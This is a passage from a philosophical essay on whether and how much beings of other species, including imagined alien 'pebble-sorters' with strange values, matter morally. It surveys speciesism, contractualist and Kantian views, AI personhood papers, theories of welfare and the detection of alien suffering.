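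McMahan adds that ties affect helping and harming differently. A father has a much stronger reason to save his own child than to save a stranger, but his reason not to kill a stranger is about as strong as his reason not to kill his child. Similarly, McMahan says, if a human being with the mental capacities of an animal turned out not to belong to our species, our reason not to torment him would be no weaker.

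The point about harming is hard to reject, and it would protect pebble-sorters from a good deal of harm. McMahan's grouping of species with race is less well supported, because he calls it clear without arguing for it. He also takes Williams to be defending meat-eating, but Williams says that opponents of speciesism quite often have a point about particular policies towards animals.

Savulescu also argues that species is arbitrary, because it is defined by who can interbreed with whom, or by chromosomes, and neither has any moral significance. He imagines us discovering that half of all human beings are made of silicon instead of carbon, and expects that nobody would much mind. Grau agrees, but thinks this is because both halves would still count as human. In his view, "human being" as used in moral life is an everyday concept that is older than the science of biology and already includes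 values.

Grau takes this idea from the philosophers Cora Diamond and Raimond Gaita. Gaita holds that the concept is built out of the ways people respond to one another. Diamond points out that people do not eat their dead. A corpse feels nothing and has no plans, but people still treat it as a human body and not as meat. Grau uses this example against Savulescu, who argues that withdrawing feeding tubes from patients in a vegetative state shows that people really value only the characteristics of persons. Grau places Diamond with Williams among philosophers who hesitate to let a moral theory overrule practices like the treatment of the dead. Singer, Savulescu and McMahan are more willing to revise such practices, and Grau doubts that argument will ever fully settle the disagreement.

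Appealing to the everyday concept of a human makes it harder to exclude aliens. If silicon people count as human because they share human life, then ancestry isn't what matters, and aliens might qualify too. In his own summary of the lecture, reproduced in the blog post *Bernard Williams* (2013), Williams proposes that we consider "who might belong with 'us'". A pebble-sorter that had worked on the ward for twenty years might belong, though a new arrival probably would not.

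Savulescu also accuses Williams of relying on a disputed account of reasons. Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from motives she already has. Savulescu thinks the badness of pain gives everyone a reason to relieve it, whatever their motives. He says that on Williams's account, parents who didn't care about their children would have no reason to. Grau replies that Williams counts loyalties and patterns of feeling as motives, as well as desires, and that imagination and reflection can change these motives, so indifferent parents may well have a reason to care.

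Grau has a better reply, which doesn't depend on who is right about reasons. If some reasons hold regardless of what we want, a reason to care about human beings as such could be one of them. Savulescu would have to show that it isn't, and a general theory of reasons isn't enough to show that.

### How strong the preference can be

"Humans first" can mean at least three things.

- **A tie-breaker.** When two pains are equal, a human may relieve the human's. If the pebble-sorter's pain is even slightly worse, the pebble-sorter gets the medicine.
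- **A limited extra weight.** Human pain counts for more, so the human may get the medicine even when the pebble-sorter's pain is somewhat worse. A large enough difference reverses the choice.
- **A licence to ignore outsiders.** The pebble-sorter's pain gives humans no reason to do anything, however bad it is.

Williams doesn't think that putting humans first permits us to disregard other animals. He says we have reasons to listen to our sympathies and extend them to other animals, and he quotes the dictionary's definition of "humane" to show that doing so is part of being human. His examples suggest that he wants the preference for humans to be more than a tie-breaker. In one, rescuers at a burning building commit as many resources as they can as soon as they hear that there are humans inside. He also doesn't think people who use insecticides must first prove that humans are better than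 insects.

Williams's argument supports a weaker preference for humans than his examples suggest. He argues that loyalty to one's species is a coherent ethical idea that people already use. That could be true of a loyalty that only broke ties between human and nonhuman interests. Williams never says how much more it may do, and Grau explicitly declines to say when being human should count or for how much. If the argument succeeds, it therefore supports using species loyalty as a tie-breaker and leaves room for giving it more weight.

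Supporters and critics of the view disagree less about its weakest form than their language suggests. McMahan allows that if shared humanity is a significant tie, it may strengthen our reasons to help a human being. Grau reports that Savulescu also grants at various points that special relations might justify a little partiality. Neither accepts that the tie could carry much weight, and McMahan denies that it makes harming outsiders any easier to justify.

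### Persons instead of humans

Shelly Kagan, who imagined the robots captured for dissection, thinks that most people who seem to favour humans actually favour persons. He also rejects Singer's charge of prejudice. The philosophy paper *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* sets out his reasoning. Kagan thinks prejudiced people base their beliefs on evidence that they would reject as inadequate elsewhere. Someone who finds it intuitively obvious that human pain counts for more isn't doing that if they also give weight to moral intuitions on other subjects.

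*Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* defends the same conclusion with a different argument. It argues that because able, well-informed and sincere philosophers disagree about speciesism, neither side can reasonably call the other prejudiced. At most, both defences show that speciesists are not prejudiced. An unprejudiced belief can still be false, and if the doctor is mistaken, her sincerity makes little difference to the pebble-sorter with a toothache.

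Kagan's own proposal is modal personism. McMahan explains in *On ‘Modal Personism’* that Kagan defines a person as an individual who is self-conscious and at least minimally rational, and gives persons' interests more weight than similar interests of other beings. Kagan also gives extra weight to the interests of "modal persons", beings that are not persons and cannot become persons but could have been. An adult whose severe cognitive disability arose from an accident of early development is a modal person, but a dog with similar mental capacities is not, because nothing in its nature would have let it become a person.

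The pebble-sorters plan, trade and argue about their own conduct, so they are persons by Kagan's definition. If a pebble-sorter and a human are in equal pain, Kagan's view gives no reason to prefer the human. A pebble-sorter with severe brain damage would count as a modal person and rank above a dog of similar abilities. In *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, Singer agrees that Kagan's view is not a form of speciesism. The view would rank aliens lower only if they feel pain but have no self-consciousness and never could have had it.

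Most of the objections concern beings that are not persons. McMahan thinks that if the lost chance of being a person raises a being's moral status, a chance that still exists should raise it at least as much. Otherwise a baby born without most of its brain would have a higher status than a healthy newborn, which he finds impossible to believe. But if potential persons count too, a late-term foetus may matter more than a severely disabled adult, and so may a dog if scientists learn to turn dogs into persons by altering their genes. In a reply quoted by BioEdge, a bioethics news site, David DeGrazia says we may regret that an accident kept someone from becoming a person, but he doubts that the lost chance gives anyone a higher status now.

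A sentientist will also ask why being a person should make a toothache count for more, since any dread or lost work that comes with it already counts under equal consideration.

### Preferring one's own kind without a further ground

Some people think a preference for one's own kind needs no justification. In *Why I Am Not a Successionist*, an online post, Nina Panickssery rejects the idea that humans should welcome AI successors that are happier or morally better than they are. Her reason is "a preference toward my own kind", which she says biology has hardwired into her. She agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that required biological humans, but her opposition does not rest on one. She compares her preference to favouring her family over strangers with similar traits. She would not sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people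 could replace them.

Panickssery accepts very gradual improvement in which each generation comes from the last and endorses the next, as when our ape ancestors evolved into humans. She contrasts this with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and good, then peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet.

One commenter replied that he also has a hardwired desire to hurt people who vigorously oppose him, and that he works hard to set it aside. Another called the comparison misleading, because that desire undermines a person's other goals while a preference for humans need not. The first answered that preferring humans does undermine his other goals, since he also wants happiness for minds of every kind. His argument is stronger, because biology explains why people have a preference, but they still have to decide whether to act on it.

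The family example is also weaker evidence for partiality than it seems. Killing or sterilising your relatives to make room for better people is a terrible wrong, but so is doing it to a stranger's relatives. The example is therefore convincing mostly because killing or sterilising anyone is wrong. To isolate partiality, we would need a case in which nobody gets hurt, such as humans gradually choosing to have no children while gentler beings settle the empty land. Many people would still regret that, and their regret is better evidence for Panickssery's view than her own example.

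In the comments she adds that she doesn't expect anyone else to prefer her family to their own, but does expect people to agree that everyone has the right to prefer their own. A pebble-sorter could claim the same right. Both sides can use Williams's argument from loyalty, so it is fairer than a claim that humans are worth more, but less useful for settling a dispute between humans and pebble-sorters.

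### Headache, medicine and planet

In variant A, a tie-breaker does not apply, because agony and a headache are not close to a tie. A limited extra weight for human interests doesn't justify the human's refusal either, because a weight large enough to make a human headache count for as much as alien agony would not be limited. The human could refuse on the ground that the sufferer is a pebble-sorter only if humans were permitted to ignore outsiders, and Williams does not say that they are.

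In variant B the doctor may give the medicine to the human, unless her job requires her to treat all patients alike. A pebble-sorter doctor may give it to the pebble-sorter for the corresponding reason. If the alien's pain is slightly worse, a human doctor who uses species only to break ties must treat the alien, but one who gives human pain some extra weight may still treat the human. Kagan counts both patients as persons, so on his view the doctor might as well toss a coin when the pains are equal.

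In variant C, loyalty gives humans a reason to keep the planet, and they may defend themselves if the pebble-sorters attack. Williams also suggests that species too different to share a life might agree not to attack each other and coexist at a distance, which would be the obvious solution if there were a second planet. Without one, the answer may depend on how many pebble-sorters there are and what they would otherwise suffer, because enough agony could outweigh any limited preference for humans. If instead the pebble-sorters were there first and the humans arrived later, loyalty would still give the humans a reason to want the planet. But if McMahan is right about harming, loyalty would not make it any easier to justify killing or tormenting the pebble-sorters to get the planet.

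## The view that moral claims belong to members of a community

Loyalty cannot settle a dispute between humans and pebble-sorters, because each side is loyal to its own kind. Defenders of another family of views start from such disputes. They think that moral claims arise between beings who can live under common rules, and that what these beings owe each other depends on which rules both sides could accept. On these views, a being's species does not matter, and suffering alone is not enough to give it a moral claim.

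### Hume's defenceless creatures

David Hume, in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), imagines a species that lives among humans and can reason, but is so weak in body and mind that it could never resist us or make us feel its resentment. He thinks "the laws of humanity" would bind us to treat these creatures gently, but that justice, strictly speaking, would not restrain us. They could own nothing against our wishes and would have to hand over whatever we wanted, and only our compassion would limit what we did to them.

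Hume reaches this conclusion because he thinks the authority of justice comes entirely from its usefulness. People are partial to themselves and their friends, and most things are in limited supply, so rules about property keep the peace. If nature provided everything in abundance, nobody would need to claim anything as their own. After a shipwreck, people may seize whatever will save them, no matter who owned it. Property rules would be equally useless between humans and the weak creatures, since the humans would lose nothing by ignoring the rules.

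Hume excludes the creatures from justice because they are weak, and he never mentions what they value. He describes justice as spreading from families to societies, and then to separate societies that deal with each other for mutual advantage. Pebble-sorters who could fight back or had something to trade would fit easily into this account.

Hume thinks humans plainly stand in this relation to animals. He adds that the superiority of Europeans over American Indians "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" towards them, and that the Europeans then abandoned justice and even humanity. His wording suggests he thought the colonists were mistaken about their position. But if they had been right, under his theory they would have owed the Indians only gentle treatment, which his own example shows the powerful can easily fail to give.

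### Bargains and reasonable objections

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier asks which constraints self-interested agents would accept for the sake of mutual benefit. Each party starts with what it could get without the other, not counting what it could take by force, and they bargain over the extra that cooperation would produce. Gauthier measures what a party gives up as a fraction:

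relative concession = (the most it could claim − what it gets) ÷ (the most it could claim − what it would have alone)

The fair bargain makes the largest of these fractions as small as possible. Suppose humans alone can make four doses of painkiller a day and pebble-sorters alone can make two, but together they can make ten. Cooperation adds four doses, so humans could claim at most eight and pebble-sorters at most six. If each additional dose is worth as much to its owner as the one before, the fair split gives humans six and pebble-sorters four, so each side concedes half of the four extra doses it could have claimed.

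If the pebble-sorters' pain were twice as bad, making every dose twice as valuable to them, the result would be the same, because the top and bottom of their fraction would both double. If they could add nothing to production, there would be no extra to divide, and they would have no claim to a share, however much they suffered. Gauthier accepts that animals and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit.

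Peter Carruthers excludes animals for a different reason. In *The Animals Issue* (1992), he treats moral rules as those that rational agents would agree on to govern their dealings with one another. He imagines Astrid, an astronaut who has left Earth for good and throws darts at her cat for fun. He thinks this is wrong because it shows a cruel character, but that the cat has no claim against her. His reason for denying the cat a claim would not apply to a pebble-sorter that could understand and accept rules.

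T. M. Scanlon's contractualism gives much less importance to power. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he proposes that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Hume's creatures could reasonably reject a principle that let humans take everything from them, and their inability to enforce the objection would not weaken it. On his account, we owe this kind of justification primarily to beings that can assess reasons, though Scanlon also considers appointing trustees to object on behalf of beings that cannot. He also thinks pain gives us a reason to relieve it even when we owe the sufferer no justification.

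### Holding one another to account

P. F. Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) describes what it is like to belong to a moral community. People resent those who injure them, thank those who help and forgive those who apologise. When they cannot hold someone responsible, they suspend these attitudes and treat him as a person to manage, cure or train. Strawson's topic was free will, so he wasn't proposing a test for whose pain matters. He says this detached attitude can include pity, so humans could pity a pebble-sorter even if they thought it pointless to blame one.

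Stephen Darwall, in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), gives the example of a man standing on your foot. Your pain gives him a reason to move, and it gives anyone else who could move him a reason to do so. But you can also demand that he move, and blame him if he refuses. Darwall thinks moral obligations involve demands that members of a community have the authority to make of one another.

Nagel's argument about the burns ward concerns only the badness of the neighbour's pain. Someone could accept this argument and still hold, with Darwall, that a being needs more than pain to have a moral claim. Most philosophers who hold views of this kind therefore allow that an outsider's suffering can count, but deny that suffering alone makes the outsider a member of the community, with the authority to demand help.

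### Unable, unwilling, or merely strange

A being might be called an outsider because it cannot understand the community's rules, as a rat cannot understand a rule against gnawing cables. It might instead understand the rules and ignore them, as a bandit ignores the rule against theft. Or it might keep every rule but have unusual values, like a harmless eccentric who spends his evenings counting bottle tops. A theory that excludes the rat might not exclude the bandit, and hardly anyone would exclude the eccentric.

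Hume allows harsh treatment of those who are unwilling to keep the rules. A good man stranded among ruffians must arm himself with whatever he can find, whoever owns it, and has no duty to be concerned for people who "no longer merit his care and attention". A nation may stop keeping the rules of war if its enemy keeps none. Strawson's account suggests a different view, because indignation at a bandit treats him as a member of the community who has broken its demands. On that account, a pebble-sorter that cheats humans might deserve punishment, but cheating would not make it a thing to be managed.

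Alien values alone make a being strange, in the way an eccentric person is strange. Carlsmith's example of law-abiding paperclip enthusiasts shows that a being can have odd aims and still behave well. Strange aims might even make a bargain easier, since humans and pebble-sorters have no use for each other's museums and heaps of 101 pebbles, though both may want the same quarry.

*Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar 2026) explains that for the philosopher John Rawls, anyone with two capacities, a sense of justice and a conception of the good, is a full member of society for questions of political justice. A conception of the good is a person's view of what makes life worthwhile. It can be very odd, as long as it is reasonable, meaning roughly that those who hold it can live on fair terms with people who disagree. The paper gives the example of an artist devoted to her work who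 doesn't care whether she is happy. A life spent on prime-numbered heaps seems to qualify just as well.

It is harder for pebble-sorters to have a sense of justice. Rawls requires members to act from fair principles, not just to behave well when it benefits them. A pebble-sorter whose only basic aim is building heaps might keep its promises because quarrels interrupt the sorting, then break them when doing so would get it a better quarry. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a sense of justice depends on how reliably someone would keep to the principles when circumstances change, not on what they feel while doing so. By that standard, a pebble-sorter that would keep its word whichever side was stronger has a sense of justice.

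Such reliability may be unlikely in a creature that ultimately justifies everything it does by appeal to pebbles. If it cares about fairness for its own sake, it shares one basic aim with many humans. Its values could still be alien, since alien values are ones that overlap little with ours. So Rawls's account requires something in common, but much less than a shared view of what is worth doing with a life.

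### When a being cannot speak for itself

Infants and some people with severe cognitive disabilities cannot bargain, accept rules or hold anyone to account. The argument from atypical humans applies to theories that require these abilities, just as it applies to theories that require intelligence. The same problem arises with aliens. Suppose a disease destroys the pebble-sorters' ability to reason but leaves them as sensitive to pain as before. A human who burned one for fun before the epidemic would have wronged it. If she burned one afterwards, a strict contractualist could criticise her cruelty but could not say that the pebble-sorter had a claim against her.

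Hume can reply that burning the pebble-sorters is still wrong because it is inhumane, and Carruthers can add that decent societies have good reason to discourage cruel characters. In practice, the pebble-sorters might get much the same protection. But the explanation is less convincing, because burning them seems wrong because of what it does to them, and this was just as true before the disease.

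Rawls offers a partial reply for humans. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar report that he required only the capacity to develop the two powers, which covers children, and that he postponed a full discussion of people who lack it. They note that Eva Kittay and Martha Nussbaum, among others, found this unsatisfactory. Carruthers argues that rational agents would protect all humans because people love their relatives and a rule that sorted humans by rationality would invite abuse. This would help sick pebble-sorters while they had healthy relatives to insist on it, but if the whole species fell ill, nobody would be left to do so.

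Scanlon's trustees are more promising. A trustee could object on a pebble-sorter's behalf to its being burned without understanding heaps. But contractualists must decide which beings can have trustees. If every being that suffers can have one, contractualism protects much the same beings as sentientism does, though it may weigh their interests differently. Scanlon says that severely disabled people's birth to humans gives us a strong reason to treat them as we treat other humans. Limiting trustees to beings born to humans would exclude the pebble-sorters, but it would base protection on a special tie instead of on justification, so the earlier doubts about such ties would apply.

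### Korsgaard's lawmakers

In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), Korsgaard keeps Kant's idea that rational beings make the moral law together but rejects his conclusion that they have duties only to one another. She argues for a moral law that also protects beings who have no part in making it, much as a parliament can pass a law that protects toddlers without giving them a vote.

1. When a person pursues an end, she treats it as good in a way that gives others reason to respect it.
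2. Many of her ends, such as food and freedom from pain, are good only because they are good for her.
3. In pursuing them, she therefore assumes that what is good for a creature like her matters.
4. Animals that cannot reason are also creatures for whom things can be good or bad.
5. To be consistent, she must hold that what is good for them matters too.

Carlson objected that Nagel jumped from the claim that a pain is bad for someone to the claim that it is bad absolutely. Korsgaard replies that each of us already makes this jump on our own behalf whenever we act, so we cannot refuse to make it for other creatures. The third step is the disputed one. A more traditional Kantian could answer that a person's ends matter because a rational being has chosen them, in which case the argument does not show that a sick pebble-sorter's comfort matters. Korsgaard finds this implausible for pain, because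 someone who protests at being tortured objects as an animal that is being hurt, and would have the same objection even if she had never made laws for herself.

If that is right, the epidemic changes much less than a strict contractualist must say. The pebble-sorters can no longer help make the rules or take responsibility for breaking them, but the rules still cover what humans do to them. Korsgaard's argument requires membership only for making the law, not for being protected by it, so it can base the protection of the weak on what happens to them. That makes it the strongest reply here to the charge that the community view abandons them.

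### Persons by convention and persons by capacity

Some recent writers on AI also base moral standing on something other than suffering. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community confers for its own purposes, and the community can grant some of them without the others. Under maritime law a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the damage it caused, which is useful when the owner is far away. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 without claiming that it was conscious. On this approach, humans could let pebble-sorters own quarries and make them liable for accidents without giving them a vote.

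Recognition depends partly on whether the newcomer follows the community's norms, so peaceful pebble-sorters would have a good chance of it, but no guarantee. Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a collective choice and deny that facts about a being's nature can force that choice. On their view, a society that refused to recognise pebble-sorters might be unwise, but it would not have overlooked a fact about who they were.

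Leibo and colleagues do offer a practical reason for restraint. They say people have learned from terrible experience how easy it is to justify hurting a group once they can describe it as a mere means, and that talk of dignity helps stop such arguments. This will persuade people who fear their group could be hurt next, but it is less persuasive to a society confident that nobody will ever treat it that way, which is the position of humans towards Hume's defenceless creatures.

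Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that any being with Rawls's two powers is a person and is owed respect as one, whatever humans decide and even if it cannot feel anything. They do not believe that current AI systems have these powers. But they imagine systems without feelings that have kept fair rules and helped to produce a common surplus, and that humans then refuse a share because they feel nothing. They also imagine giving such a system as much feeling as a shrimp has, and argue that it would be strange if so small a change raised its standing from that of a chair to that of a citizen.

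The shrimp example is good evidence that a slight capacity to feel is not enough to make a being a citizen. It gives no reason to think that a citizen's agony is unimportant, or that only a citizen's agony matters. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar follow Rawls in holding that humans owe animals compassion, though not justification. A pebble-sorter with both powers would have the standing of a person and would also be in pain. If it lost its reason, it would have only the claim to compassion.

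Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, give relationships a larger role. They argue that nobody can verify whether an AI is sentient, so its moral standing should come in degrees and depend on the relations people form with it. They build on the relational accounts of David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh. For example, they cite a study which found that the mental health of people using Replika, a companion app, got worse after the company changed the app's personality. That is evidence of harm to the users and a good reason to regulate the company, but it is not evidence that the app itself has a moral claim.

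Leibo and colleagues' argument from uncertainty does not apply to pebble-sorters, whose pain is stipulated. Their appeal to relationships does apply, with uncomfortable results. They recount how American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan named and promoted their bomb-disposal robots and risked their own lives to protect them, while knowing that the robots could not suffer. No human has any such attachment to a pebble-sorter burning to death on a planet that no human has visited. If standing depended on attachment alone, the robot would have more standing than the pebble-sorter. Attachment may well create special duties, as it does between parents and children, but it is a poor test of whether a stranger's suffering matters.

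### The three variants again

In variant A, pebble-sorters who can keep rules have a strong case for help. If members of both species sometimes need such help, both would gain from an agreement that anyone will accept a headache to spare someone else agony, so even Gauthier's bargainers could agree to it. Scanlon thinks it is wrong to refuse a slight sacrifice that would prevent something very bad. On Darwall's account, the pebble-sorter could also demand the help and resent a refusal. If the disease has destroyed the pebble-sorter's ability to reason, Hume's laws of humanity and Korsgaard's argument still support accepting the headache, but Gauthier's theory gives a human without sympathy no reason to accept it.

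In variant B, the answer depends largely on whose medicine it is. A hospital that serves both species needs rules that both can accept. Pebble-sorters could reasonably reject "humans first", and humans could reasonably reject "pebble-sorters first", so a coin toss would be fair. If humans made the medicine without help, Gauthier's bargainers would let them keep it. The sick pebble-sorter could still have an equal chance through a trustee or through Korsgaard's law, but a strict contractualist would give the medicine to the human.

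The rules may cease to apply in Variant C. If only one species can survive, the case resembles Hume's shipwreck, and each side may do what it must to save itself, within the limits of humanity. If the pebble-sorters could survive elsewhere but not flourish, ordinary rules about who already lives where would still apply and would favour the humans.

Scanlon would compare the objections of individuals rather than add up the suffering on each side. Humans would therefore not have to leave merely because they were outnumbered a thousand to one, though they might if only total suffering mattered. But a single pebble-sorter facing lifelong agony would have a stronger objection than a human who would merely have to move house. The comparison becomes much harder if the human would die. It is harder still if the pebble-sorter's main loss is its heaps, because humans know what a burn is like but have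 little idea how bad it is for a pebble-sorter to live without a pile of 101 pebbles. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar raise the same difficulty about artificial persons, because they think we would understand very poorly what grounds such persons had for reasonable objection.

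## What can harm a being that does not share our values

Whether living without a pile of 101 pebbles is bad at all for a pebble-sorter depends on what welfare consists of. In an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit divided theories of welfare into three kinds, a division philosophers still use. Hedonists hold that someone's life goes well or badly for them only because of how good or bad their experiences feel. Desire theorists hold that someone's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want them. The theories agree much less often about pebble-sorters than about humans, since most people both want friends and enjoy having them.

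### Three theories and one lost heap

Suppose a pebble-sorter spends ten years building a heap of 8,191 pebbles, a prime number, on a remote beach. The night after it leaves for home, a storm scatters the heap. The builder never finds out and dies content many years later.

A hedonist says the storm did the builder no harm, because it did not change how the builder's life felt. A toothache that same night would have harmed it. On this theory, a pebble-sorter's values matter only because they affect what it feels, so news of the storm would have harmed the builder only by making it grieve.

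If a drug makes the pebble-sorter happier locked in a cell with no pebbles than it ever was on the beach, hedonism implies that its life has improved, which is an awkward result. Robert Nozick made a similar objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by imagining a machine that gives people any experiences they like. He thought people had good reason not to plug in for life, because they want to do things, not just feel as if they had. A pebble-sorter would have even more reason to refuse, since it wants the heaps to be correct, however sorting them feels. A hedonist can reply that the refusal only shows what the pebble-sorter wants, and that people want many things that do them no good.

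On the desire theory, the storm harmed the builder, even though the builder felt nothing, because it wanted the heap to stand and the heap fell. Desire theorists must also say which desires count. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease and strongly wanting him to recover. Years later, after Parfit has forgotten the meeting, the stranger recovers. This hardly seems to make Parfit's own life better. Some desire theorists therefore count only desires about one's own life. On that version, losing the heap on the beach would still harm the builder, since the heap was its life's work, but the loss of a heap that strangers built on another continent would not. This restriction may leave out much of what pebble-sorters care about, since they want correct heaps to exist whoever builds them.

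An objective-list theorist judges the pebble-sorter's life against the list. The pebble-sorter may do well on knowledge, because it understands a lot of arithmetic. But if it has no friends and wants none, its life is going badly in that respect, by a standard it rejects. The philosopher Peter Railton objected to such theories on the grounds that something can hardly be good for a person if it would not appeal to her at all even when she was fully informed and rational. Ladak has a similar worry about conscious beings that have no preferences. Knowledge might count as good for such a being, but it is hard to see why that should matter morally if the being doesn't care about it.

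The list theorist can answer that each kind of creature has its own list. Friendship might be good for humans because they are social animals, and sorting might be good for pebble-sorters because of what they are. This makes the theory much less alienating, but it also means that the pebble-sorter's passion for heaps partly determines what is on its list.

A toothache harms the pebble-sorter under hedonism because it feels bad, under desire theories because the pebble-sorter wants it to stop, and under most objective-list theories because they list pain as an evil.

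### Whether strange desires deserve any weight

Even if frustrated desires can harm people, we can ask whether a desire for prime-numbered heaps is too silly to count. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined a man who can support himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee, but whose only pleasure is counting the blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. Rawls identified a person's good with the plan of life he would rationally choose if he knew the relevant facts. He expected readers to suspect that the man was neurotic, and perhaps had learned early in life to dislike other people's company. But he concluded that counting grass is good for the man if he really can enjoy nothing else and nobody can change that.

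A passion for counting grass is some evidence that something has gone wrong in a human, because humans can usually enjoy other things. All healthy pebble-sorters have a passion for heaps, so theirs is not evidence of a problem. Rawls's reasoning therefore applies more easily to pebble-sorters than to the man who counts grass.

Parfit described a man who cares in the usual way about pain and pleasure, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. On Monday he will choose an agonising operation on Tuesday over a mildly painful one on Wednesday. He knows the agony will be his and will feel just as bad as pain on any other day, and when Tuesday comes he minds it as much as anyone would. Parfit thought this attitude was irrational, though the philosopher Sharon Street has since argued that someone could hold it coherently.

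Even if Street is right, the operation on Tuesday will hurt the man more. His attitude on Monday toward that pain doesn't determine how much it will harm him. Similarly, a pebble-sorter that believes its philosophers' doctrine about wounds may refuse to carry painkillers, but it will still want the pain to stop once it has burnt its hand. Its liking for heaps is more like the liking for counting grass, because acting on it doesn't expose the pebble-sorter to suffering it will later wish it had avoided.

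The economist John Harsanyi, a utilitarian who measured welfare by preferences, argued in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior* (1977) that some preferences should not count. He replaced the preferences people state with those they would have with full information and careful reasoning. He then excluded antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, because he thought utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards others, and goodwill towards one person cannot require anyone to help him hurt another. Harsanyi still counted a malicious person as a member of the moral community and excluded only the hostile part of his personality.

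Harsanyi's test excludes desires that rest on mistakes or hostility, but it does not exclude desires merely because they are strange. The followers of Biko, who built heaps of 91, would presumably stop wanting such heaps if they reasoned more carefully, since 91 is 7 times 13. The test would also exclude a pebble-sorter's wish to see a rival suffer. It would keep the desire for a heap of 101, which depends on no mistake and involves no wish to harm anyone. It would also keep the desire for the planet in variant C, because the pebble-sorters would be equally pleased with an uninhabited one.

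Excluding malicious preferences, as Harsanyi does, may still let too many others count. Suppose a pebble-sorter wants to scatter a human's woodpile because it contains eight logs. The wish is not malicious, because the pebble-sorter has nothing against the owner and only thinks that eight is incorrect. Harsanyi would therefore have to weigh it against the owner's wish to keep the woodpile. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who worried about counting people's preferences about what others should have, would have ignored it. Many human wishes about how the neighbours live raise the same problem.

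Scanlon gave a different reason for caution in his 1975 article *Preference and Urgency*. He imagined a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man may want the monument more than food, but Scanlon denied that this gives him as strong a claim to help building it as he would have to help getting enough to eat. By the same reasoning, a pebble-sorter may have a stronger claim to a painkiller than to a quarry, even if it prefers the quarry.

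A pebble-sorter could complain that humans had ranked its needs by human standards. But food and freedom from pain are useful to almost any creature, whatever its aims, so humans and pebble-sorters could probably agree that both are urgent. They would find it much harder to agree about the quarry. Losing it could still harm the pebble-sorter, because Scanlon's argument shows only that how much a loss harms someone is a separate question from how much others must do about it.

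### How an observer could tell that an alien is suffering

So far we have assumed that the pebble-sorter feels pain. Someone who met real aliens would have to work out when they were suffering, and could easily get it wrong.

Suppose an alien walks across hot coals every morning. It is suffering only if it feels pain and minds it. It may enjoy the heat, or it may find the heat painful and accept it for some purpose, as marathon runners accept sore legs. It might even feel pain without minding it. Leonard Dung, in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, mentions people with pain asymbolia, who may not find their pain bad.

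An observer can also see distress where there is none. A shriek might be a greeting, or a reflex like the movements of a surgical patient under anaesthetic. Alien values make this mistake more likely, because people often judge what hurts a creature by what it avoids. A pebble-sorter that backs away from a heap of eight may disapprove of the heap without feeling any pain.

An observer who knows what an alien wants can better judge whether it is in pain. Suppose a pebble-sorter, an alien that values heaps of pebbles, is burned and gives up a cherished heap for an anaesthetic. The burn is probably hurting it. If the anaesthetic also stops its shrieking, the shrieking was probably a response to the pain. To use this test, the observer has to know that the pebble-sorter values its heaps, but doesn't have to value them too.

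These tests assume that the alien feels something. Schwitzgebel and Pober, in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, think we may presume that aliens are conscious if they behave in sophisticated ways, because otherwise humans would be inexplicably lucky to be conscious. They do not extend this presumption to machines designed to mimic the outward signs of consciousness. Their argument does not help determine which experiences feel bad.

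### Geoffrey Lee's quasi-conscious aliens

Some philosophers doubt that the difference between suffering and its absence is as significant as it seems. In *Alien Subjectivity and the Importance of Consciousness*, Geoffrey Lee (2012) asks what would follow if reductive materialism were true, meaning that conscious experience is just some complex physical or functional property. For illustration, he supposes that human consciousness consists of neurons firing in synchrony about forty times a second, which combines information from different parts of the mind. An alien without neurons might combine information in some other way, so its inner state would function like consciousness without being consciousness. Lee calls such a being quasi-conscious if its state is just as significant as ours, and he argues that reductive materialists should accept that quasi-conscious beings are possible.

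Lee argues that if consciousness is a complex physical property, people cannot discover which one it is by attending to their own experience. A scientist who had never been conscious, but who knew everything about human brains, would know better than we do what our consciousness is. Lee doubts that this scientist would find anything special in humans that the aliens lacked. The question of whether the aliens are really conscious might then be empty, since the answer wouldn't reveal any important boundary.

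Lee mostly sets morality aside in this paper, but he points out that people ordinarily think real pain is worse than an unfelt counterpart because the two are so different in nature. If they are not so different, that reason for considering real pain much worse becomes much weaker.

Parfit rejected the idea that such a question could be empty. He imagined a strange creature wriggling after an injury and could not believe that choosing between "it is in great pain" and "it feels nothing" could be just a choice of words. The best support for Parfit is that Lee's scientist may be a poor judge of pain, because it knows which brain state pain is but has never been in that state. Someone who had read every book about teeth could still be shocked by her first toothache. Lee could answer that she has only found a new way of knowing a fact she already knew, but people may need to know it that way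 to judge how bad pain is.

One could also reply to Lee that his aliens are conscious because their inner states play the right functional role. Lee answers that a definition loose enough to cover a human baby and a sophisticated android might have to cover bumblebees and smartphones too. But if an injured alien's state is morally as significant as pain, humans have as much reason to end it as to end pain, whether or not they call it conscious.

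### Kammerer's ethics without sentience

François Kammerer, in *Ethics without sentience*, goes further. He also assumes materialism, and concludes that conscious feeling is probably not what makes pain matter.

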